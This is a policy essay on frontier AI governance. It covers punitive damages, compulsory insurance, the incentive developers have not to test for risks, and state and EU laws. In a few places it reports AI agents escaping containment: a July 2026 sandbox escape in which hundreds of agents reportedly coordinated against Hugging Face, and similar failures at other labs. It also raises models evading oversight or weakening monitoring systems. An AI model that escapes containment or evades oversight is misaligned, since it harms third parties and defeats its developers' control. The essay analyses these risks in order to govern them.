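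Near misses therefore have to be common for punitive damages to work. In *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), Weil explains that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times as large as the maximum insurable loss. With Trout's limit of $20 billion, that would be $20 trillion, but with only ten near misses per catastrophe it would be $200 billion. The uninsured $5 billion company in Ramakrishnan's footnote would need forty near misses per catastrophe to reach that same $200 billion. Weil concedes that if warning shots turn out to be rare, "we may need to consider backstop approaches" such as the approval system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs for drugs.

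A developer might also learn to prevent the warning shots without making a catastrophe any less likely. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that this is a problem and says it is why his formula gives so much weight to *EP*. But both *EP* and *N* are difficult to estimate. To estimate *N*, he would have evaluators consider each route to catastrophe and estimate the chance that the system could take it and the chance that it would. The total expected harm from these routes is a minimum for *N*, since the evaluators may have missed some. The jury would then have to decide what a reasonable person would have estimated before the system was trained or released. A regulator would have to make much the same judgment about catastrophic risk, but a jury makes it after a system has shown a fault.

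Courts would also have to change the law. They now reserve punitive damages for outrageous conduct, such as reckless indifference to other people's rights. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of more than nine times the plaintiff's actual damages would be constitutional, and the patient's $1.6 billion is 800 times her loss.

The economist David Tan doubts that smaller disasters would slow the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two players who compete for a prize that only the winner gets. A catastrophe would hurt both players, whoever caused it, so the loss counts equally against deploying now and against waiting, and doesn't affect the choice between them. Tan finds that private liability can restore caution if it reaches twice the loss that each player would suffer in the catastrophe, but nobody could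 enforce it after an existential disaster, and no company could pay for harms on that scale. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the loser gets nothing, whereas so far several companies have sold similarly capable models at the same time.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil's proposal for compulsory insurance would raise the required cover with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to the announcement of a talk he gave at Harvard College (2026). Developers pay premiums while they are still solvent, so if safer developers pay less, they have a reason to take care even against harms that would bankrupt them. The law has to require the insurance because a company gains nothing by insuring against a debt it could never be made to pay. Comments that the Institute for Law & AI published on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) add that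 insurance probably won't work without liability.

Some evidence from other industries supports this. Trout cites studies of environmental damage which find that companies take less care when they could not pay for the harm, and that compulsory insurance can help.

Suppose the $5 billion developer in Ramakrishnan's footnote had to buy $20 billion of insurance at a premium equal to the insurer's expected payout. The developer would then face the cost of $25 billion in harm. Even under strict liability, it would buy the advanced programme, which has a total cost of $175 million, compared with $260 million for the basic programme and $225 million for the comprehensive one. That is a substantial improvement, but the developer would still not find the best programme worth buying, and $175 billion of the harm would remain uncovered.

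Insurers would have to be willing to sell the policy and able to tell a safe developer from a dangerous one. They are now trying to reduce their exposure to AI risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Trout says that standard policies almost always exclude failures of critical infrastructure. Based on conversations with insurers, he expects them to charge 6% to 10% of the sum insured for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and to mostly refuse to cover much more than $500 million.

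Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could tell which developers are safe. As Trout reports their argument, cyber insurance shows how hard it is to price a particular company's technological risk. Insurers rely instead on facts that are easy to check, such as the company's size and the sector it serves. In the worked example, this would undo most of the benefit, because a developer that pays the same premium whichever programme it buys has no reason from the premium to choose a better one, and it goes back to the basic programme.

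Trout answers that a government agency would have the same difficulty. Insurers can make cover conditional on precautions, as cyber insurers do when they require employees to log in with more than a password. Even a crude premium based on size makes a risky business more expensive, which may discourage developers from releasing too much too fast. These points are reasonable, but an insurer needs to know which precautions work before it can require them. The login measure was already well understood when cyber insurers began to ask for it, whereas nobody has an equally reliable method for keeping a highly capable model under control.

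Trout warns against requiring many companies to buy small policies that cover ordinary mishaps. He would require only the few developers at the frontier to buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophic risks. They could not use their own insurance subsidiaries, because a subsidiary would have little reason to challenge its parent. Ordinary insurers are unlikely to sell such a policy, so he would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Mutuals have the best record of reducing losses, and this one could borrow engineers from its members. If the developers failed to agree, the government could force insurance companies to form a pool.

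The price of a $2 billion policy would do little by itself. The developer in the footnote would still choose the basic programme, though only narrowly. Trout relies more on the mutual to inspect its members and pay for safety research. This fits poorly with Ramakrishnan's preference for negligence, because courts often judge care by the industry's usual practice, and a single insurer covering the whole industry could save money by keeping that practice undemanding. Trout therefore prefers to combine insurance with strict liability, which works worse than negligence once the harm exceeds what the developer and its insurer can pay.

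### The nuclear precedent

In the early days of nuclear power, insurers would not cover the plants. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which capped operators' liability and had the government indemnify them. Congress later phased out this indemnity for commercial plants. Each operator now buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute, up to a limit.

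Trout finds the private part of this system encouraging. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and bases premiums partly on what it finds. The government charged roughly flat fees for its indemnity, which did not reward operators for being safer. A similar arrangement for AI would have far fewer members to share the cost. They would have good reason to watch one another, but a single catastrophe might bankrupt several.

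Weil objects to the cap, arguing that it makes sense if the aim is to ensure that victims receive compensation, but not if the aim is to make companies reduce the risk. Trout would accept a high enough cap, because he expects that beyond some level of damages neither developers nor insurers would take any more care. That level might be very high. In Ramakrishnan's footnote, the developer under strict liability does not buy the comprehensive programme until it faces more than $37.5 billion in damages.

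The nuclear precedent is also weak support for relying on insurance instead of regulation, because nuclear operators have always needed a government licence as well. Weil thinks AI is different because regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, while nobody knows how to write rules that would make frontier AI safe. But that lack of knowledge also makes it harder for an insurer's engineers to know what to look for.

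### Money set aside before release

A legislature could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of money, or to deposit it with a public body before they release a model. A company in trouble could spend its ordinary assets on risky bets before the victims win their case, but it cannot spend the deposit.

Economists disagree about whether asset requirements are better than insurance. According to research that Trout cites, asset requirements may work better when a company mainly controls how likely an accident is, and insurance when it mainly controls how bad the accident would be. Evans and Gilpatric favour asset requirements for companies in financial distress. Trout replies that an asset requirement brings a company closer to ruin, because the company has to shut down if its assets fall below a threshold. An asset requirement also doesn't bring in an outsider to examine the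 developer's precautions.

In any case, the $5 billion developer would have to find at least another $25 billion before the comprehensive programme became worth buying. The requirement might keep it out of the market, which would prevent the harm but leave frontier AI to the richest companies. In Ramakrishnan's first example, a developer would have to put up $5 trillion to face the full difference between the two releases.

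### Making directors pay

Ramakrishnan sketches two versions of personal liability for a company's directors and senior officers. In the first, they would have to pay for a catastrophe their company wrongfully caused if it had not hired competent, independent outsiders to investigate that kind of risk. In the second, they would be liable if the company had not used a safety measure that a comparable developer was using and that would plausibly have prevented the catastrophe.

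Directors could pay only a tiny part of a $200 billion loss, so making them personally liable would do almost nothing for the victims. It could still change decisions, because the company pays for the precautions while the directors risk their own money. Suppose a director of the company in the footnote has $100 million to lose and owns 0.1% of the shares. Replacing the basic programme with the comprehensive one cuts her expected personal loss by $900,000, and her share of the extra cost is only $190,000, so she has good reason to vote for it. A founder with the same personal fortune but 20% of the shares would bear $38 million of the extra cost and have good reason to vote against it. For personal liability to influence directors, the law would have to stop the company or its insurer from paying on their behalf.

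The first version would let directors protect themselves by hiring outside investigators, so it is close to a legal duty to hire them that is enforced only after a catastrophe. It would give directors no new reason to act on what the investigators found. Personal liability could also make gambling for resurrection more attractive. After a disaster, directors who could lose their own fortunes if the company cannot pay have even more to gain from a risky attempt to save it.

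## Why liability can discourage developers from looking for risks

Ramakrishnan's footnote describes a developer that knows exactly how likely it is to cause a disaster, but a real developer has to run tests to find out. If a test reveals a danger and someone later gets hurt, the victim's lawyers can use the results to show that the model could cause the injury and that the company knew it. As Ramakrishnan points out, evidence of that knowledge can expose the company to punitive damages. A company concerned only with its own finances may therefore prefer not to run the test, or to stop investigating once it sees a worrying result.

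Suppose a developer thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that its new model has a flaw that would do $200 million of harm. A test costing $1 million would reveal the flaw, and fixing it would cost $30 million. Running the test, and fixing the flaw if there is one, costs $4 million on average and prevents an average of $20 million in harm, so it is worthwhile for society. But if victims could prove their case only one time in ten without a test report, a developer that doesn't test would expect to pay $2 million in damages, which is less than the $4 million it would expect to spend on testing and fixing.

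The developer would refuse the test even if it were free. Once the developer has a report describing the flaw on file, victims would almost certainly win their lawsuits, so it has to spend the $30 million. Without the test, the flaw costs it only $20 million in expected damages.

Courts can reduce the advantage of ignorance by asking what a careful developer would have found out, and by treating a failure to test as negligence. But the victim still has to prove that the model caused her injury, and the best evidence may have come from the test the developer didn't run.

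### The record of toxic products

Lawyers know this problem best from chemicals and medical products. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) describes a system that gives manufacturers "immunity for ignorance". Victims must produce scientific research showing that a product can cause their kind of illness, and usually only the manufacturer is well placed to do that research. Some courts excuse a company whose research was as thorough as the science of the day allowed, but plaintiffs can usually sue elsewhere. Even in those courts, if a jury decides that the research fell slightly short, the company loses its excuse and plaintiffs can use the research as evidence against it.

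The legal scholar Margaret Berger also explained, in *Eliminating General Causation* (1997), why a company may rationally decide that testing and disclosure are against its interests. She wanted to stop requiring victims to prove that a product can cause the kind of harm they suffered.

Wagner documents the case of the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that the A.H. Robins Company sold in the 1970s. A company scientist wrote that Robins had inadequate animal data on the device's long-term safety. Another memo, written when the device had been on sale for almost three years, said it was "about time" to collect data on how conditions inside the uterus affected the device. Robins did start a two-year study on baboons eight months after sales began. One animal in a group of eight died, and three in a group of ten suffered a perforated uterus. Doctors never received the results. According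 to a lawyer for the victims, the company's defence team did not tell Robins's officials what it learned, so that the officials could testify that they had no evidence of unusual danger. Estimates put the number of women with serious, irreversible injuries in the tens of thousands.

Robins did not escape liability in the end. A Kansas court's 1987 decision on punitive damages cited evidence that the company had dropped or concealed unfavourable studies and burned hundreds of documents. Robins also wanted to avoid regulation. It apparently failed to disclose that the device contained copper, because the FDA might then have regulated the device as a drug.

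No toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce. Wagner also studied 43 chemicals in detail and found almost no correlation (0.09) between the number of patents mentioning a chemical and the number of long-term animal studies on it, so companies were not testing more where they were innovating more. The number of published court cases, however, was strongly correlated (0.94) with the number of epidemiological studies. This fits her argument that research brings lawsuits, but it would also fit lawsuits prompting research, which Wagner notes happened with the drug Bendectin. She admits that nobody can currently prove that tort rules cause manufacturers to avoid learning about their products.

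A comparison that she makes only in passing may be more telling. New drugs and vaccines go through extensive safety testing, while most industrial chemicals do not. Makers of both can face lawsuits, but a drug company has to show regulators its test results before it can sell anything. (People also swallow drugs on purpose, so drug companies would probably test more anyway.)

In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, Wagner (2024) argues that many companies, especially in the biomedical field, have postponed or reduced their liability by controlling the research that victims need. A company that tests for risks can still shape what the public learns.

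### How well the argument fits frontier AI

Ramakrishnan thinks the incentive not to look may be stronger for AI developers than for most manufacturers. Makers of cars and consumer goods face regulators who can investigate them and order recalls, which gives them a reason to find dangers early. AI developers have faced little such regulation, apart from the recent state laws on disclosure. AI developers' ignorance of risks also matters more to everyone else, because so much of the expertise and the newest technology is inside the companies. Researchers at universities and research institutions wrote 95% of the recent human studies in Wagner's sample, so outsiders could at least partly make up for the manufacturers' inaction. But outsiders can test a frontier model before its release only if the developer lets them. Nobody yet has a good understanding of some of the worst risks, such as a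 model that evades human control.

Ramakrishnan gives regulators too much credit in one of his comparisons, though. He lists the Toxic Substances Control Act among the laws that push manufacturers to test, but that act was already in force when Wagner found so little research on chemicals. A federal committee was responsible for identifying chemicals that needed testing under the act. In 1990 it still had no exposure information for more than 1,700 of 2,226 chemicals, and its chairman said the lack of data had kept it from recommending more tests. An AI regulator that had to show a model was probably dangerous before it could demand a test might also lack the evidence to demand one.

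The argument is also weaker for some AI harms than for chemicals. Wagner writes about diseases that appear decades after exposure and have many possible causes, and she accepts that ignorance protects a company much less when the injury is immediate and easy to trace. Skipping a test would therefore do little to protect a developer whose computer worm escaped from its laboratory. It would protect a developer more if its chatbot slowly worsened users' mental health, because many of those users would have had other troubles that could also explain the decline.

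Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would only partly solve the problem. Evidence that the developer knew about the danger could still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. A legislature could abolish those awards, but having to pay only compensation often gives companies too little reason to take care. Strict liability also makes evidence of causation more damaging to the developer, because a victim with that evidence needs little else to win.

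His example is a developer that prefers an open release because misuse is harder to trace. Suppose a closed release, through a website, would cause $10 million in harm on average, and victims could trace 90% of it to the model. An open release would cause $30 million, but victims could trace only 20%. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to pay $9 million for the closed release and $6 million for the open one, which gives it a reason to choose the release that does three times as much harm. Under negligence, it would expect to pay nothing for the closed release if courts considered that choice reasonable, and $6 million for the open release if they considered that choice careless.

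### When testing helps the defence

A developer that tests thoroughly can also use its records to defend itself. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that detailed safety documentation lowers the liability of responsible developers. A developer that doesn't test may be liable even if the rest of the industry doesn't test either. The paper cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat lacked a working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one too, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio cost so little compared with the lost cargo.

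The evidence cited to show that documentation benefits companies comes mainly from nuclear power and aviation. A study of nuclear security, based on research with judges, lawyers and insurers, found that good records of how a company manages risk can significantly reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. But nuclear operators and aircraft software makers have to keep extensive records anyway. Their experience suggests that records help a company that already has them, but it doesn't show that fear of lawsuits would lead a company to create them.

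How much a developer benefits from a test also depends on what it expects to find. If it expects the model to pass, the test offers inexpensive protection against liability. The developer has much less incentive to run a test that might reveal a problem that is expensive to fix, even though society has the most to gain from such tests.

### What comes out in court

Lawsuits can also uncover information a company would have kept secret. *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (Jacob and Shapira, 2022) argues that this is an important advantage of negligence. The victim has to show what the company did wrong, so her lawyers investigate how it handles risk. Customers and others who learn what they find can then stop dealing with the company. Ramakrishnan quotes a summary of several empirical studies, which found that the threat to a company's reputation deters it more than the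 money it might lose in court.

Conor Dwyer Reynolds's 2016 study of car recalls found that private lawyers sometimes help start recalls by investigating defects. To win their cases, they often have to hire an engineer to examine the design. But cars have a federal safety regulator that can order a recall once someone has found a defect. Lawyers who found a comparable defect in a frontier model might have no such agency to take it to.

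Ramakrishnan's proposed rule for plain malfunctions would give victims less reason to investigate how the developer tested its model, because some could win without doing so. He accepts this partly because he thinks it wrong to make people with good claims pay for an expensive investigation for the public's benefit. He also expects most victims with good claims to investigate anyway, because juries award more when a company has behaved badly.

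*Raine v. OpenAI* gives some support to that expectation. The family's suit claims strict products liability as well as negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), but the complaint still describes the company's conduct in detail. It alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch of the model GPT-4o to 13 May 2024 to beat Google's Gemini by one day. The family says this squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time to search for dangerous behaviour.

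OpenAI answered in November 2025 that GPT-4o had passed thorough testing before release, including "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health", and pointed to its published results. It also denied that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it.

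The court is still far from deciding who is right. On 30 January 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped the case with twelve others so that their common legal issues and exchange of evidence could be handled together (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen suits. Lawyers expected 50 or more, and the litigation could last for years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August, the court was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

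So far, *Raine* is weak evidence that lawsuits uncover hidden information. The family alleged rushed testing in its original complaint, before it could make OpenAI hand over anything. The suit has given those allegations more publicity, and internal documents may eventually confirm or refute them, though a settlement could prevent that. A company that expects opposing lawyers to read its files also has a reason to write less down. Wagner quotes a 1987 newspaper report on companies learning which documents "never to create in the first place".

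*Raine* also doesn't show that liability made OpenAI test less. If the allegations are true, the company cut its testing short because it was racing Google. Ramakrishnan himself says that market pressure creates much of the incentive not to look for risks and that liability strengthens it. He bases this prediction on incentives and the history of other industries, and gives no example of an AI developer that tested or disclosed less because it feared lawsuits. Such decisions are easy to hide, so the lack of an example doesn't count heavily against him. But developers do publish some unwelcome findings, including OpenAI's report that one of its models could help novices create biological threats, so the effect can't be overwhelming.

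### Government investigators

Governments can demand documents without waiting for an injured person to sue. In mid-October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026).

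The FTC is relying on its existing power to examine unfair or deceptive practices. Its inquiries could uncover information much faster than a private lawsuit, including information about incidents whose victims never sued. But the FTC can only subpoena documents that exist. If a developer never tested its model for a particular danger, the FTC may usefully learn that it didn't, but it won't learn how dangerous the model is. The power to punish deception may also discourage some disclosure, since a company that says little about safety gives the agency fewer statements to check.

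Eight state attorneys general announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Many of their accusations resemble ones that states had made against Meta over social media.

### Making ignorance more expensive

If liability gives developers a reason not to look for risks, a legislature could try to counter this by increasing the damages owed by those that don't look. Ramakrishnan suggests that a developer that loses a tort case should pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. It would also pay extra if it had not hired competent, independent outsiders to look for that kind of risk. The extra money could go to the victim or to the government.

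This could work for moderate harms that victims can often prove. In the example with the $200 million flaw, tripling the damages for a developer that didn't test would raise its expected payment from $2 million to $6 million. Testing costs $4 million on average, so the developer would test. But if victims could prove only one case in a hundred, the damages would have to be more than twenty times the harm to have the same effect. The developer pays the extra damages only if it loses a case, and not knowing about the flaw makes it less likely to lose.

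Disclosure is harder to encourage. Suppose the $200 million harm has already happened and only the developer knows that its model was responsible. If the developer discloses this, it pays the full amount. If it stays silent and the victims have a one-in-ten chance of finding out, the total award would have to exceed $2 billion, ten times the harm, to make silence more expensive. For large enough harms, no multiple is high enough, because a developer can't lose more than it owns. A developer with $5 billion in assets faces an expected loss of at most $500 million from a one-in-ten chance of being found out, so it has a financial reason to conceal any harm larger than that.

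The penalty for not hiring outside evaluators is more practical, because a court can check fairly easily whether a company hired any. Judging whether the evaluators were independent would be harder, because they may rely on the developer for access and future work. Victims could also use the evaluators' reports as evidence, so a developer might hire evaluators but give them a narrow assignment.

Legislatures could also make the company, not only its directors, pay for lacking a safety measure that a comparable developer used. This might spread good practices faster, but it would do little about a danger that no company has investigated, because there would probably be no measure to copy.

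Ramakrishnan doubts that such penalties would be enough, because any exposure to liability gives a company some reason not to look for risks. He says little about how large the penalties would have to be. The numbers above support his doubt for catastrophes and for harms that victims can rarely trace, but they suggest that he may be too quick to dismiss penalties for ordinary injuries.

Requiring the test before release would avoid much of the difficulty. In the first example, a fine of a little over $2 million would be enough to make the developer test, if an inspector could reliably tell whether it had done so. The requirement could be enforced before anyone was hurt, and without a victim having to prove anything.

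But a developer that tests only because it must has a reason to choose a test that will find nothing. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge let serious safety problems persist despite a regulator and formally correct procedures. A duty to investigate needs someone outside the company who can tell a serious investigation from a superficial one.

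## Which developers are covered and what they must disclose

A legislature that wants developers to investigate their models has to decide which developers the law will cover. Covering everyone who trains a model would burden thousands of universities and small companies, and the few officials who understand frontier AI would spend their time on models that pose no danger. Lawmakers can set the threshold by the computing power used in training, what the model can do, or the size of the company.

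### Computing power

A law can cover any model whose training takes more than a certain number of additions and multiplications. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Training a model with 500 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the European threshold but under the American one. Doubling the text brings the total to 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is over both thresholds.

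The main advantage of a computing-power threshold is that it works early. A developer has to reserve computing power long before training ends, so it knows in advance that a model will cross the threshold. Recital 112 of the AI Act calls for early notice for this reason. Caputo (2025) adds that regulators can see which companies are buying computing power on that scale, and that for years using more of it predictably produced more capable models.

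That link has since weakened. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1 and a much smaller model, o1-mini, both trained to reason at length before answering. O1-mini could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) conclude that o1-mini almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that same month. They cite a Microsoft paper that put o1-mini at 100 billion weights, though they warn that the figure could be wrong. By the rule of thumb, a model of that size would reach the threshold only after training on about 170 trillion tokens. A model like o1-mini also does better with more time to think, and a developer can run hundreds of copies together, but neither adds to its training compute.

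The total is also hard to define. If a developer uses 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model and another 0.3 × 10²⁶ to generate artificial training data for it, the model is over the threshold only if the second figure counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether training runs that fail and restart should count. Developers have an incentive to leave out operations that would put them over the threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes accounting standards that would leave less room for this. The standards are also meant to avoid discouraging safety work, which could happen if computing power spent on making a model safer pushed it over the threshold.

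As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will also start to cover ordinary models. If the price halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $12.5 million in six years, and many companies with no dangerous products could afford it. The Center for Data Innovation points out that the European Commission can amend the EU's thresholds itself, while California's law only requires an annual reassessment. California's technology department must send its first recommendations to the legislature by 1 January 2027.

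### Measured capabilities

The law could instead cover any model with dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into well-defended computer systems. The EU uses a capability test alongside its computing threshold. Under EU law, a model with "high impact capabilities" poses systemic risk regardless of how much computing power it took, and the Commission can classify a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The EU could therefore cover a model like o1-mini. According to the Commission's summary of *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting either test, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model should not be classified as posing systemic risk.

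Ball and Ramakrishnan think it is too early to rely mainly on capabilities to decide which developers the law covers. Experts disagree about which capabilities are dangerous and how to measure them, and they may appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. A model that answers every question on a virology exam might trigger the law even if it is no more useful to a terrorist than a textbook. The law might also miss a model that can hack well because nobody ran the right test.

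A capability trigger would also discourage testing, much as liability does, because a developer could stay outside the law by never finding out what its model can do. The government could run the tests instead, but it would still need another way to decide whose models to test.

### The size of the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Legislators without technical training can keep track of the companies at the frontier, which change more slowly than their models do. The sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Ball worked on the paper before joining the White House science office, and is now at OpenAI.

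They compare AI developers to banks. Regulators can approve one drug at a time because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight, so much financial regulation applies to the whole institution. An AI developer may likewise become riskier without changing any model, for example by letting a spy steal an important algorithm or quietly abolishing an internal safety committee. Two models may also be dangerous only in combination. In one example, a developer removes hazardous biological data from its most capable agent but keeps that data in a weaker model that the agent could use.

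Regulating the company also avoids the need to define a "new" model. Developers constantly retrain and combine their models, and a law that required a full report after every small change would be unworkable. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it has found, and separately on decisions that carry a substantial risk of severe harm.

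A company might try to divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Courts and regulators already deal with this trick in banking and labour law, and it would be easy to spot among so few companies. A more serious problem is that dangerous capabilities may spread to small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to that.

The table applies each trigger to four hypothetical developers.

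| Developer | Over 10²⁶ operations | Dangerous capabilities | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $1 billion in AI research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI giant with a small model that is expert at hacking | Missed | Caught if someone tests for it | Caught | Caught |
| Laboratory with no customers that spends $2 billion on a powerful model for its own research | Caught | Caught if someone tests for it | Missed | Caught |
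| Start-up that spends $20 million turning a downloaded model into an expert hacker | Missed | Caught if someone tests for it | Missed | Missed |
| Retailer that spends $50 million on a large, harmless customer-service model | Caught needlessly | Not caught | Caught needlessly | Not caught |

California, New York and Illinois combine two of these triggers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the important duties apply only to large developers, so the laboratory with no customers would be exempt from them, however much money it had raised from investors. Spending is therefore a better measure than revenue.

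Even for a large developer, the main duties apply only to models above 10²⁶ operations. The large developer in the first row would have to publish a safety report on its biggest model but not on its small model that is expert at hacking. A system like the EU's, which automatically covers models above a computing threshold and lets officials add others, handles the small model better. None of these laws has a good way to find the start-up in the third row before it causes harm.

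### Harm before release

Many duties in these laws begin when a developer offers a model to other people. By then the developer may have spent months using the model inside the company to write software and run experiments. During that time, a model with a hidden fault could pass the fault on to its successors or weaken the security systems it was supposed to monitor. Some models may never be released. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that keeps a powerful model to itself and uses it to trade on financial markets.

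The most prominent real case is the July 2026 escape from OpenAI's test environment, or sandbox. According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026), the target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. A lawyer interviewed in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) said that hundreds of agents had coordinated. The harm came from OpenAI's own research, not from a customer misusing a product, so a check on the day of public release would have come too late to prevent it. Within a few weeks, Anthropic, Meta and the British government's AI Security Institute also announced serious failures to contain agents, so the problem is evidently not limited to one careless company.

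The EU's rules are weakest before a model reaches the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act covers general-purpose models only once they are on the EU market and excludes models still in research and development. A developer may have to notify the Commission that such a model is coming, but the Act does not otherwise govern what the model does inside the laboratory.

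The three state laws cover internal use more directly. A large developer's published safety plan must explain how it manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must also send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of these risks, normally every three months. It can choose another reasonable schedule in California, but in New York the state must agree to the change.

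Three months is a long time in frontier AI, and the state receives only a summary of what the developer chose to assess. But a regulator that reads these summaries at least knows about a powerful model before the public does.

### What the laws require

California's law is the model for the other two states. It requires large developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. *California SB 53* (2025), AGORA's copy of the law, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping its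 developer's or user's control.

By the time it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. It can remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but it must say what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. A smaller frontier developer needs to publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses.

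New York's governor signed the final version of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act largely follows California's law, but it requires developers to report incidents much faster and creates a dedicated office in the state's financial regulator. Large developers fund the office, which can add reporting requirements.

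New York also forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement mostly covers the company's addresses, owners and contacts. Unlike licensing, the requirement doesn't involve anyone deciding whether the model is safe enough. A developer that never files owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, in addition to its share of the office's costs.

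In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require outside audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 2028, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's result. The auditor can see the unredacted documents, and the developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

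The audit covers the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure. The auditor might find that the developer ran every hacking test in its framework, but not assess whether those were the right tests.

In the EU, the AI Act sets the legal duties, and developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that a signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market. The public sees much less than the office does. Developers publish summaries only where necessary to reduce risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Code also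 requires independent outside evaluators to test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | In force | January 2027 | Filing from 2027, frameworks and audits from 2028 | Enforceable since 2026 for new models, from 2027 for older ones |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations, or high-impact capabilities |
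| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | As little as 2 days, under the Code |
| Outside review | Must describe its approach to it | Must describe its approach to it | Yearly audit of compliance | Outside evaluation under the Code, with exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

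All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The two-day European deadline applies to serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

The EU can fine a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue up to $1.5 billion, while any of the three states can fine it at most $1 million for a first violation. Delaying a profitable release by a day could easily cost such a company more than the state fine. The state fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but does not face them.

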